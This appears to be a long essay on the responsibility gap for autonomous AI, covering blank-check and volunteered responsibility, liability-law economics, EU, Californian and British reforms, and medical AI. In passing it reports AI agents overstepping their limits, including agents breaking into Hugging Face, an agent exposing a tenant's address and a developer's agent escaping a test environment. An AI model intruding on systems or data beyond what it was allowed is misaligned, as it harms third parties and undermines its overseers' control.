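Suppose that after the death at the corner, the manufacturer withdraws its vans, retrains them on pictures of kneeling people and limits their speed in the dark. On Tigard's proposal, taking these steps counts as holding the vans accountable, though an engineer would call it fixing them.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) sides with the engineer. He compares retraining a model to retraining a badly brought-up dog, and says neither amounts to holding anything responsible. Both belong to what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we manage or treat something instead of blaming it. This is awkward for Tigard, who otherwise follows Strawson.

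Punishment, unlike repair, also lets people tell an offender that they did wrong and warn others. Retraining one company's vans does not make another company's vans drive more carefully. If withdrawing the vans makes anyone more careful, it will be the manufacturer, which loses money while they are off the road. It would then be simpler to say that people are holding the manufacturer responsible.

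Regulators ground a type of aircraft after an unexplained crash without waiting to find out whether anyone was at fault. They could likewise suspend an autonomous system until its developer shows that it is safe to use again. The dead man's family may care a good deal that no other van will do the same thing. But suspension would only prevent further deaths. It would not make anyone answerable to the family for this one, so the second step of the dilemma, that no one is responsible, would still be true.

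### Signing a blank check

If machines cannot be responsible, perhaps a person can volunteer to be. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggested that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous military robots do, even without any other causal link to the robots' actions. They called this "blank check" responsibility. In exchange for the prestige of high office, the person gives up some control over their own future to a machine that nobody can predict.

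Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extend the idea to all robots, with whoever switches a robot on vouching for it. They compare two stories. In one, a robot goes on a killing spree and a mob blames you, although you had nothing to do with it. In the other, you switched the robot on after publicly promising to answer for anything it did. The mob's blame seems much fairer in the second.

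They distinguish the blank check from three other ways of making a person answer for a robot. A martyr volunteers only after the harm. A community can also impose the burden on someone who did not volunteer, framing them if it acts before the harm and scapegoating them if it acts afterwards. Only the blank check is both voluntary and settled before anyone knows what the robot will do. They reject a further option, pretending that robots care about our disapproval.

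Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the person who switched on a robot was careless, they are already to blame and the promise adds nothing. If they were not careless, blame does not fit them, and no promise can change that, just as people cannot become hateful merely by announcing that they are. Champagne and Tonkens answer that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do", especially if there is no other fault. They point out that the robot would have done nothing if no one had vouched for it.

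Kiener has the stronger argument here. Williams's lorry driver would have killed nobody if he had stayed at home, but we do not say he was indirectly at fault for setting off. If it was reasonable to switch the robot on, that decision does not become unreasonable just because there is no one else to blame.

A defender of the blank check could say that the volunteer accepts punishment but not blame, and point out that criminal law already convicts people of some minor offences without proof of fault. Kiener replies that those offences carry little stigma, whereas killing civilians carries a great deal, and that a commander who agrees in advance cannot foresee what she will have to answer for. Letting her decide case by case would be fairer, but she might always decline, which would leave the responsibility gap open.

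### Can saying so create responsibility?

Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are. He compares this with a promise. If a man promises to help his friend move house on Saturday, he owes the friend his help, and the friend can release him. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kiener says that we have the power to make promises because people benefit both from having this kind of authority over what others owe them and from being able to give it to others.

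Victims have a similar interest. The tenant whose address the charity's agent exposed may want someone who owes her an explanation, not just someone who offers one out of kindness. She may also want to decide when she has heard enough. If the developer's chief engineer says "I will answer for this", the tenant gains both. Unlike a blank check, such a declaration can come after the harm.

Only people who took part in developing or using the system can offer to take responsibility, because victims might find an offer from a stranger insulting. The offer is worth more from someone whose part was important or close to the harm. Taking responsibility is usually optional, though Kiener thinks it can become a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it. An employer could also make it a condition of certain jobs.

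The comparison with promising works well for explanations but less well for apologies, which Kiener says make sense only from someone responsible for what happened. If the engineer's responsibility consists only of duties she has just given herself, it is not obvious what she is apologising for. An apology on behalf of the company would make more sense, because the company released the software and, on Erskine's account, can be a moral agent.

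On Kiener's later view, many people are answerable for what an AI system does before any of them declares that they are. He adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when people fail to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains and requires the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but could not should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver who hit someone despite taking care should now face the family. If that is right, a declaration only picks out one of the many people who are already answerable, so that the tenant knows whom to contact.

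### A duty to step forward

Goetze thinks computing professionals must take responsibility for harm done by the systems they build, even if they are not to blame. He starts from familiar cases in which people answer for what someone else did. In one, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they did not understand what being a parent involves.

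He explains such cases by what he calls moral entanglement. Parents have shaped their child so much that it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins, and this gives them reason to take on the duties of someone who was at fault. Developers are similarly entangled with their systems, because they choose the training data and the goal the system learns to pursue, and judge when the training is finished. When the system does harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, help to compensate the victims where possible, and change the system and the way they work.

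This fits how conscientious engineers often feel after an accident. But Goetze makes the strength of the duty depend on how central the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who lives for her work would then owe the victims more than a colleague who did the same work just for the money. A firm could even reduce what its staff owe by employing people who care less. It seems better to base the duty on what each person contributed.

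*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing responsibility across organisations. In its example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies. Under "shared responsibilization", everyone who chose to build or use the system would voluntarily take on part of a responsibility that strictly belongs to no one.

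They divide responsibility according to who is closest to each task. The hospital and its doctors take responsibility for explaining the system's advice to patients and making amends after a mistake. The developer takes responsibility for anticipating errors and keeping them from happening again. So the radiologist would tell the family that he had relied on a technology that rarely errs, that the patient's health was his responsibility, and that he was sorry to have failed. The hospital might help with the family's costs even if it did not regard the error as malpractice, and the developer would study the case and retrain its model.

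Lang and colleagues describe this as "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Stepping forward is especially praiseworthy, and failing to do so is wrong but not blameworthy. It is wrong because all the parties knew that an opaque system would make errors nobody could trace, and chose it anyway. But if the hospital understands all this and still turns the family away, it is hard to see why nobody may blame it for doing so, even though it was not at fault for the misdiagnosis.

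They also ask people to accept some tasks that may be impossible. By their own account, nobody can explain why an opaque system misread a particular scan, or instruct it not to misread similar ones. Accepting responsibility for explanations does not enable a hospital to give them, but it can still admit what it does not know or buy a system it understands better.

| Proposal | Who accepts | What they accept | When | What the victim gains |
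|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank check | Someone of high standing, or whoever switches the system on | Blame and punishment | Before any harm | Someone to blame who agreed to it |
| Taking answerability | Anyone involved in developing or using the system | A duty to explain and perhaps apologise | Before or after the harm | A named person who owes an answer |
| Moral entanglement | Computing professionals and others whose choices shaped the system | Duties like those of someone at fault, without the blame | After the harm, because of their role | An apology, an explanation and perhaps compensation |
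| Shared responsibilization | The institution, its staff and the developer | The tasks closest to each one's work | Partly before, partly after | Amends from one party and corrections from another |

### The paid volunteer

Suppose the van's manufacturer wants someone to be responsible, but not anyone senior. It offers a 22-year-old in its call centre an extra £5,000 a year to become its responsibility officer. She signs a public statement accepting blame for anything the vans do, and each morning she presses the button that starts the fleet, or her manager does if she is ill. She has never seen a test result when the van kills the man at the corner.

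She accepted blame voluntarily and in advance, and she switched the van on, so she seems to meet the conditions that Champagne and Tonkens set in 2023. Their original requirement of high standing would exclude her, and her case shows why they need it. They defend the blank check by saying that nothing would have happened if the person had not vouched for the robot. That is true of a minister who can stop a weapon from being deployed, but not of her, because the vans would have left without her.

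Kiener's account gives a less absurd result. The woman who signed the declaration played a small part in using the van, so perhaps she can make herself answerable. But when the family asks her why anyone thought the van was safe, she will have nothing to tell them, so her declaration is worth very little. If Kiener's later view is also right, the engineers and managers still owe the family an answer despite her declaration.

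Goetze would say the same of the engineers. Parents whose child has scalded a cousin cannot fulfil their duty by sending the babysitter to apologise. Under Lang and colleagues' scheme, the woman from the call centre should not bear the responsibility either, since she can neither foresee the van's errors nor correct them, and they say that no individual should be "taking the rap" alone. But Erskine cites the political scientist Michael Barnett's complaint that guilty parties "democratize" blame, sharing it until each one's part is a meaningless fraction. If a manufacturer announced that 400 employees share responsibility for the van, the family would be no better off than if it had named the woman from the call centre.

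In this case, the manufacturer has picked its scapegoat just as arbitrarily as a mob would, although Champagne and Tonkens say that a blank check avoids the arbitrariness of scapegoating. The only differences are that the manufacturer chose her in advance and that she signed a contract agreeing to be a moral crumple zone.

Her signature means even less if she was behind with her rent and her manager hinted that the call centre might close. If she was under no pressure and simply liked the money, she may have no complaint against the manufacturer, because she agreed to the bargain. But her agreement doesn't make it accurate for other people to blame her. If a man agrees to take the penalty points for his wife's speeding, she is still the one who was speeding, and in Britain both of them commit a crime by arranging it. The family would still have a complaint, because the manufacturer has directed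 their anger at her instead of at the people who could answer them.

The result changes if the volunteer is the manufacturer's managing director, who has read the test reports and can stop a release. She can explain the decision, speak for the company and order changes. But at least on Kiener's later view, she would owe the family an answer even if she had not volunteered. Volunteering therefore adds the least responsibility for the people best placed to bear it. In their case, its main value is that everyone knows beforehand who will answer to the family.

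### Would anyone take more care?

Champagne and Tonkens claim a further advantage for the blank check, which is that it deters. People will hesitate to press the button if they know that they will suffer for what follows. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on who bears the loss. Suppose that an extra month of testing would cost the manufacturer's owner £100,000 and would reduce the chance of a death that year from 3% to 1%. Suppose too that he would give £10 million to avoid the disgrace of being held responsible for a death. Testing then reduces his expected loss by

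(0.03 − 0.01) × £10,000,000 = £200,000,

so he will pay for it. If the woman from the call centre takes the disgrace instead, the test saves him nothing and still costs £100,000. His £5,000 a year has bought him a reason to be less careful.

A volunteer who understood the risk and could afford to refuse would restore his incentive to run the extra test. If she feared disgrace as much as he does, she would want at least £300,000 to sign without the test and £100,000 to sign with it, so he would again save £200,000 by testing. Firms will therefore look for volunteers who are poor or badly informed, and having those people accept responsibility does nothing for safety.

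Even with the right person, deterrence can go too far. A truly autonomous robot, as Champagne and Tonkens describe it, acts the same whether or not anyone has accepted responsibility for it, so the volunteer's main way to avoid blame is to leave it switched off. In the earlier example, driverless vehicles caused 60 deaths a year where human drivers would have caused 100. A transport minister who had personally accepted blame for those 60 deaths would have a strong motive to keep the human drivers. Champagne and Tonkens allow that a volunteer could also earn praise for the good a robot does, but the 40 people saved would not know to thank her.

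Accepting a duty to answer is less frightening than accepting blame, and it may make people careful more reliably. A director who knows she will have to explain to the family in person why she approved the van has a reason to read the test reports first. If she approved it for good reasons, she can give them, whereas someone who has agreed in advance to take the blame whatever happens gains nothing by having been careful.

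## Can liability law be changed so that someone always pays?

A court can order a firm to pay for harm even if nobody there has offered to take responsibility for it, and a parliament can change the rules about who pays. But victims are sure to be paid only if they can prove whatever the law requires and whoever owes them the money can pay it.

### What the victim has to prove

Under a negligence rule, the victim has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). A malpractice claim against a doctor is usually a negligence claim too.

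Someone harmed by a conventional machine can look for a missing guard or a skipped inspection. The family of the man killed by the bakery's van would need to show that a careful manufacturer would have run a test revealing that the van mistook low, dark shapes for leaves. Their claim would fail because no test in common use would have revealed this, and they would probably have paid an expert to find that out.

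Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but may still have a lot to prove. Under Germany's rule for vehicle holders, the family would only have to prove that the van hit him. Product liability makes a manufacturer strictly liable only for harm done by defects, so the family would have to show that something was wrong with the van. That can be hard when even the manufacturer cannot read what the van's software has learned.

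A no-fault fund pays victims without a lawsuit. The money comes from taxes or a levy on the industry, and victims only have to show that they suffered the kind of harm the fund covers. The American statute that protected vaccine manufacturers from the Bruesewitz family's lawsuit also set up such a fund, financed by a tax on each dose. If a listed injury begins within a listed time after a vaccination, the victim doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, so people argue about the list instead of fault. Hannah Bruesewitz's parents sued the manufacturer only after failing to get compensation from the fund.

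A fund for driverless vehicles could work in a similar way, because a collision is easy to recognise. A list for AI agents would be harder to write, because they may do harm in new ways. A fund can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If every manufacturer pays the same levy on each van, none can lower its levy by making safer vans.

### How strict liability holds firms back

Suppose that a firm can earn £10,000 by deploying an autonomous unit for a year. Even if the firm takes all due care, there is a 1% chance that the unit will cause £1.5 million in harm. The expected harm is

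0.01 × £1,500,000 = £15,000,

so on average the unit costs other people more than the firm earns from it.

Under negligence, the firm pays nothing because it was careful, so it deploys the unit. Under strict liability, it expects to pay £15,000 and lose £5,000 overall, so it holds the unit back.

Now suppose the firm owns only £500,000. If the accident happens, the victims can't collect more than that, which is a third of their losses. The firm's expected payout is therefore only £5,000, so it deploys the unit after all. If the law requires the firm to insure against the full £1.5 million, an insurer that knows the risk will charge at least £15,000, and the firm holds back again.

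| Rule | What the firm expects to pay | Expected profit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (the firm is careful) | £0 | £10,000 | Deploys |
| Strict liability (the firm can pay in full) | £15,000 | −£5,000 | Holds back |
| Strict liability (the firm owns £500,000) | £5,000 | £5,000 | Deploys |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | At least £15,000 | −£5,000 or worse | Holds back |

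The theory behind this example comes from the American legal economist Steven Shavell. *Liability for Robots* treats his 1987 model of accident law as the standard one. A negligence rule gives people a reason to do a dangerous activity carefully, but those who are careful have no reason to do less of it. Strict liability gives people a reason both to be careful and to do less of the activity.

The two options in Tigard's dilemma therefore overlap. When a parliament introduces strict liability, it changes the norms so that someone is responsible, and some firms will respond by scaling back. Strict liability is less drastic than a ban, because a firm that could earn £20,000 from the same unit would still deploy it and pay for any harm. It also covers the harms that make the dilemma serious, which are those that firms could have prevented only by not deploying the system.

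But strict liability can hold back systems that are worth having. The firm compares the harm with its own earnings, which may be less than the unit's total benefit. Suppose the unit also saves other people £8,000 that the firm cannot charge them for. The total benefit is then £18,000, more than the expected harm, but the firm still holds the unit back.

The rule that applies to the workers the system would replace also matters. Suppose a human worker doing the same job has a 1.5% chance of causing the same harm, and only a third of these accidents are due to carelessness. The expected harm is £22,500, but under negligence the employer expects to pay only £7,500. If the employer is strictly liable for the autonomous unit, replacing the worker reduces the expected harm by £7,500 but increases the employer's expected payments by the same amount. A rule meant to protect victims would then give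 the employer a financial reason to keep the human worker, who is more likely to cause harm.

Parliaments can avoid this by applying the same rule to both, as Germany does for vehicles. *Liability for Robots* suggests that even if the law could not make robots safer, encouraging people to switch to them would probably reduce the cost of accidents dramatically. It proposes that lawmakers blend negligence with strict liability, and treat a robot's accident like a person's rather than like a fault in a tool.

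Shavell himself argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that once most cars drive themselves, strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability at all. Suppose two driverless cars crash and each owner loses £10,000. With no liability, each bears half of the £20,000 total. If the manufacturers have to compensate the victims, each owner gets back their own £10,000 but pays a higher price for the car to cover the other owner's loss. Each still bears only half of the total cost, so neither has any more reason to choose a safer car or travel less.

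Shavell's solution is to have manufacturers pay damages to the state instead of to the victims. Each owner would then bear their own loss and also pay, through the price of the car, for the other owner's. But victims would have to rely on their own insurance, when most people want liability law to compensate victims. The argument is also weaker for someone like the man at the corner, who had not bought a van. Without liability, the people who make and use vans would have had no financial reason to consider him.

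Compulsory insurance may also be hard to price. Insurers have decades of claims showing how often vans hit people, but very little experience of AI agents breaking into databases. If they cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 5%, they may charge for the higher figure or refuse to insure the agent. If no insurer will cover an agent, requiring insurance effectively bans it.

### What the European directive covers

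The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products, including AI. Its new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

Software now counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a firm that sells someone else's system under its own name. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If two firms are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the whole amount from either, which solves the problem of many hands for compensation. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape liability to victims.

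A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The European legislators thus reject the excuse that Matthias thought learning gave manufacturers.

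The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but some presumptions make this easier. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A court might also presume a defect in a delivery van that drives over a kneeling man. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, victims only have to show that a defect was likely, and don't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

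The dead man's family would therefore have a much better chance than under negligence. But the manufacturer could still escape liability through the development risk defence if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the van was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the defence fails if a university laboratory had a method that would have found the defect, even if common tests would have missed it.

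If no such method existed, the manufacturer pays nothing. This is close to the case that worries philosophers most, in which the system does something no one could have foreseen. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest, so a country could close this gap for driverless vehicles. The directive also preserves other claims under national law, including the German family's claim against the vehicle's holder.

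Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. They can't claim merely because they lost money or because someone exposed their private information. The tenant whose address the charity's agent published could claim only if the experience had caused her medically recognised psychological harm. The council could not claim at all, because it is not an individual. Data protection law might help the tenant, but she would have to bring a separate claim under it.

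Lost money is likely to be a common complaint about agents that shop and make payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. If a European bank did the same, the new directive would not help its customers recover the money from the agent's developer.

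The directive also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a firm with £500,000 could still deploy a unit that might do £1.5 million in harm. If the liable firm is insolvent, or if nobody is liable under the directive, member states may compensate people injured by defective products from a fund, but they do not have to. The fund should preferably not be financed by taxpayers. In a country without such a fund, the victim of an insolvent developer may get very little.

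### The withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. It would have applied to claims based on fault, so it would not have made a careful firm pay. For those claims, courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did. This might have helped people with losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as a job applicant rejected by a careless employer's software because of her race.

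In a debate on 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed sharply over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

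Kokalari's reply does not meet the demand for compensation, because the AI Act sets requirements for developers and deployers and allows regulators to fine them but does not entitle victims to damages. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also less helpful than it sounds. The Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers of defective software liable in much the same way as manufacturers of defective chargers, so the dispute should be about what the directive does not cover.

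The directive leaves out AI that is still being tested. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it had not put the product on the market or into service. A developer whose agent gets out of a test environment and damages someone's property might be able to prove this. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir interviews Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Uuk says that several members of the Parliament, including Axel Voss, have pointed to gaps that leave people and businesses without full protection when developers' experiments go wrong. Voss is a German Christian Democrat, so the demand does not come only from the left.

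Some support also comes from the industry. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

### California removes an excuse

California has made a smaller change. Under a 2025 law, AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The barred defence is close to the excuse Matthias gave for the programmer in his Mars rover example.

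AB 316 stops defendants from treating the machine as though it were a third person. Courts sometimes hold that a careless person is not liable because someone else freely chose to do the damage. If a shopkeeper carelessly leaves a ladder out and a burglar uses it, a court may decide that only the burglar is liable for the theft. Without AB 316, a developer could try to argue that its agent, like the burglar, freely chose to do the harm, and that the developer is therefore not liable. That might have given developers a legal reason to make their agents more autonomous, or at least to describe them that way.

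But the law does not require a careful firm to pay. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, as the California Senate clarified by amendment in September 2025. Suppose the charity's tenant lived in California, and the developer had tested its agent on thousands of locked pages without seeing an intrusion. The developer could no longer argue that the agent broke in on its own initiative, but it could still argue that it took ordinary care and could not have foreseen the break-in, and it might well win.

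The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It stops people from using an AI's autonomy to excuse their own carelessness, but it does not close the responsibility gap.

### Britain names a company

Britain has gone further for vehicles. Since April 2021, *Automated vehicles: liability of insurers etc*, the first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, has made the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim need not prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. Because motor insurance is compulsory, compensation also does not depend on whether the manufacturer or owner can afford to pay. The law caps the insurer's liability only for damage to property. If the government had listed the bakery's van as able to drive itself, the van's insurer would have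 to compensate the man's family.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with crimes and regulation instead of compensation. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who sits in a self-driving vehicle and could take control, but is not controlling it. While the vehicle drives itself, this person commits no offence arising from the way it drives. They lose this immunity if the vehicle signals them to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed. They remain responsible for matters such as tolls and where they leave the vehicle parked.

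Responsibility for the driving moves to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this company is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. It must be of good repute and good financial standing, and its name must appear in a public register. A vehicle that needs no one inside, like the bakery's van, must also have a licensed operator who detects and deals with problems during the journey.

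According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), if the company's vehicle breaks traffic law, regulators may impose sanctions, including financial penalties and orders to put things right. Misleading the regulator about safety can be a crime. The company must appoint a manager, with that person's consent, who is responsible for the information it provides.

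Like the blank check, this arrangement has the advantage that everyone knows before any accident who will be responsible. But unlike the woman from the call centre, the company can change the vehicle and pay for its mistakes, so the manager volunteers only for a task that a manager can do.

The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's test car, because her job was to monitor the car and intervene immediately if needed. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. People who supervise test vehicles, or who drive cars with advanced driver assistance, are still legally drivers. The Act therefore removes the moral crumple zone for users of an approved vehicle but leaves it in place for people who supervise vehicles that are not ready to drive themselves. From January 2027, regulations will forbid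 firms to advertise a car as "self-driving" unless the government has listed or authorised it, so that people do not confuse the two kinds of vehicle (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026).

### How fast can the law change?

The second option in the dilemma requires norms to change quickly. These reforms took very different amounts of time.

| Reform | Formal start | Law passed | Takes effect |
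|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | January 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 2022 | October 2024 | For products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | 2022 | Never | Never |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | November 2018 | May 2024 | In stages, with full implementation expected in the second half of 2027 |

California changed its law in less than a year, according to the dates in BillTrack50's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but it only removed one defense from an existing rule. Reforms that decide who pays or is held responsible when nobody was careless have taken much longer. The European Commission proposed the Product Liability Directive about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The directive's definition of a product still covers AI agents because "software" is broad enough to include them, but its list of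 damage leaves out much of the harm that agents are likely to do.

After a reform takes effect, older products may stay under the old rules. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, says the new directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. If the bakery's van had been on the road since the summer, the 1985 directive would normally govern the family's claim against the manufacturer, no matter when they sued.

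The British reform has been the slowest. The official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland began consulting in 2018 and made 75 recommendations in 2022. Parliament passed the Act in 2024, but in June 2026 the government was still consulting on the safety standard that vehicles must meet. *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) proposes that they should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, nearly nine years after the first consultation.

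Yet this slow reform may arrive roughly when Britain needs it. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) noted that fully driverless passenger services had yet to launch anywhere in Europe. The minister cannot authorise a vehicle under the 2024 Act until the safety standard takes effect. Britain has therefore combined the dilemma's two options, holding most driverless vehicles back while it changes the norms. However, Simmons & Simmons report that a pilot scheme should bring the first passenger services before the full system is ready.

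People could start using AI agents without any such authorisation, so the law has had to respond to harms that were already happening. A parliament can realistically change the law quickly if it only wants to remove a bad excuse. If it wants someone to pay for harm that nobody could have prevented with more care, it should expect to need at least four years, and it will have to decide what firms may do in the meantime.

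### After the payment

Suppose the law works as intended and the van's insurer pays the family in full within a month. The payment does not show that anyone deserved blame, because the insurer would have paid however careful everyone had been. Similarly, a state may owe reparation for a wrongful attack even if no soldier is to blame. If the manufacturer was careless, a quick payment may make this less likely to be discovered, since the family no longer has to prove it.

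The family may also never learn why he died. A claimant under the European directive can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, though the court may protect trade secrets. A family that settles early gets its money sooner but gives up this chance, when it might have preferred to wait a year and find out what the manufacturer knew.

Britain plans to keep explaining an accident separate from paying for it. Under the part of the 2024 Act on *Policing and investigation*, government inspectors will investigate accidents to understand and reduce the risks, and it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". They will publish recommendations that nobody has to follow. The family could then read an inspector's expert account of why the van mistook a man for leaves, but they may still want to hear from the people who decided that the van was ready.

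Whether payment prevents future deaths depends on what insurers can find out about firms' safety precautions. Suppose two firms each earn enough from an autonomous unit to afford the premium. One spends £2,000 on a safety check that keeps the risk of a £1.5 million accident at 1%. The other skips the check, and its risk is 1.2%, which adds £3,000 to the expected harm. If the insurer can verify the check, it will charge the second firm at least £3,000 more, which exceeds what that firm saved by skipping it. Otherwise, it will charge both firms the same, and the careful one will be £2,000 worse off.

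## How does medicine assign responsibility for autonomous AI?

When a doctor renews a prescription that she should have stopped, the patient knows whom to complain about. A board can take away the doctor's licence, and her insurer pays if she was negligent. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), drawing on an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, contrasts this with an AI service in Utah, where a complaint could concern the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, a state agency, the pharmacy, or the patient who accepted the terms of service. If high-stakes work is permissible only when someone is responsible for it, that rule should be easiest to defend in medicine.

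### Why patients need someone responsible

Patients usually can't judge whether a treatment is right for them, so they rely on someone who has a duty to judge it carefully. Doctors accept this duty of care when they join the profession, and other people do not have it.

Consent mainly requires accurate information, although it can also seem to require a responsible person, because a patient who agrees to an operation expects somebody to stop if it goes wrong. Suppose a clinic tells a patient that software will read her scan, how often it makes mistakes, and that there may be nobody to blame if it makes one. She could still agree, and that might be wise if she would otherwise wait six months for a doctor. Her consent would mean much less if the clinic had disclosed this only on the ninth page of its terms.

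Patients also have a claim to an explanation. Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, held workshops with 31 developers, clinicians, patient representatives and other experts. They discussed an AI system that looks for signs of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. One participant said transparency matters most after an error, when patients may want redress or a second opinion. The clinicians wanted to know why the system had flagged a particular part of a slide, but did not ask for details of the software. Most participants thought a person should give patients serious news such as a cancer result.

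Patients need someone to take care beforehand, tell them the risks and answer to them afterwards, but that person need not deserve blame for every injury. If someone had to, surgery would be impermissible, because patients sometimes die after operations in which nobody made a mistake.

### Answerable without fault

Giubilini argues that medicine already works this way. A doctor who misses an early skin cancer has to explain herself whether or not she was negligent, because looking after the patient's interests is part of being the patient's doctor. Under the Bolam test, which English courts use, she is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what she did as proper. If she passes the test, she still owed an explanation, and the one she gave was satisfactory.

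Giubilini extends this to a doctor who relies on AI. If the system diagnoses better than she does, she can tell the patient so, and she may have acted in the patient's best interest even if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. He concludes that if people deny that medical AI creates a responsibility gap, they must be thinking of answerability, since the doctor may not deserve any blame.

Lang and colleagues object that this takes the accepted standard of care for granted, when the question is whether that standard is good enough. Giubilini accepts that patients might be entitled to some minimum accuracy, or to more of a doctor's time. But he points out that the duty to provide these would fall on the health system and its funders, since a dermatologist who is given ten minutes for each patient cannot decide to take thirty.

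Giubilini cites the philosopher Alex John London, who observes that much of ordinary medicine is opaque to the people who practise it. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it steadies people's moods, relying on evidence that it did. This is a good argument against banning opaque tools altogether, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a doctor can answer for a particular mistake in a diagnosis she could not explain. A psychiatrist can see that lithium is not working and try something else, but when a scan is wrongly read as clear, the patient goes home and nobody checks the scan again.

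Both arguments also assume that a doctor is involved. Giubilini sets aside cases in which AI decides alone, although he thinks his points may apply to whole health systems. On his account, people are answerable as professionals only for what their profession obliges them to do. He imagines a doctor who refuses to perform an abortion that the law does not permit. People may blame or praise the doctor, depending on their view of abortion, but the doctor is not answerable as a professional because no professional duty required the abortion. A software company could try the same defence by saying that it never took on a doctor's professional duties.

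The defence should fail because a company that offers diagnoses to the public has an obligation to guard against wrong ones, whatever it calls itself. On Kiener's account, that obligation is enough to make the company answerable. But the company has no equivalent of a doctor's licence, so it is harder to make it answer for a wrong diagnosis.

### One missed melanoma

Suppose an AI system classifies a photograph of a woman's mole as harmless, but the mole is an early melanoma, and the cancer spreads before anyone discovers the mistake. In trials, the system missed 5 of every 100 early melanomas while dermatologists missed 10, and its developer could not have known that it would miss hers.

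If a dermatologist examined the mole and used the AI only for advice, she owes the electrician an explanation. She can describe what she saw, how far she relied on the AI and why she did not order a biopsy. If the mole was bleeding and she ignored this because the software classified it as harmless, a malpractice claim will probably succeed, and the hospital will pay as her employer. If the mole looked ordinary, the claim will probably fail.

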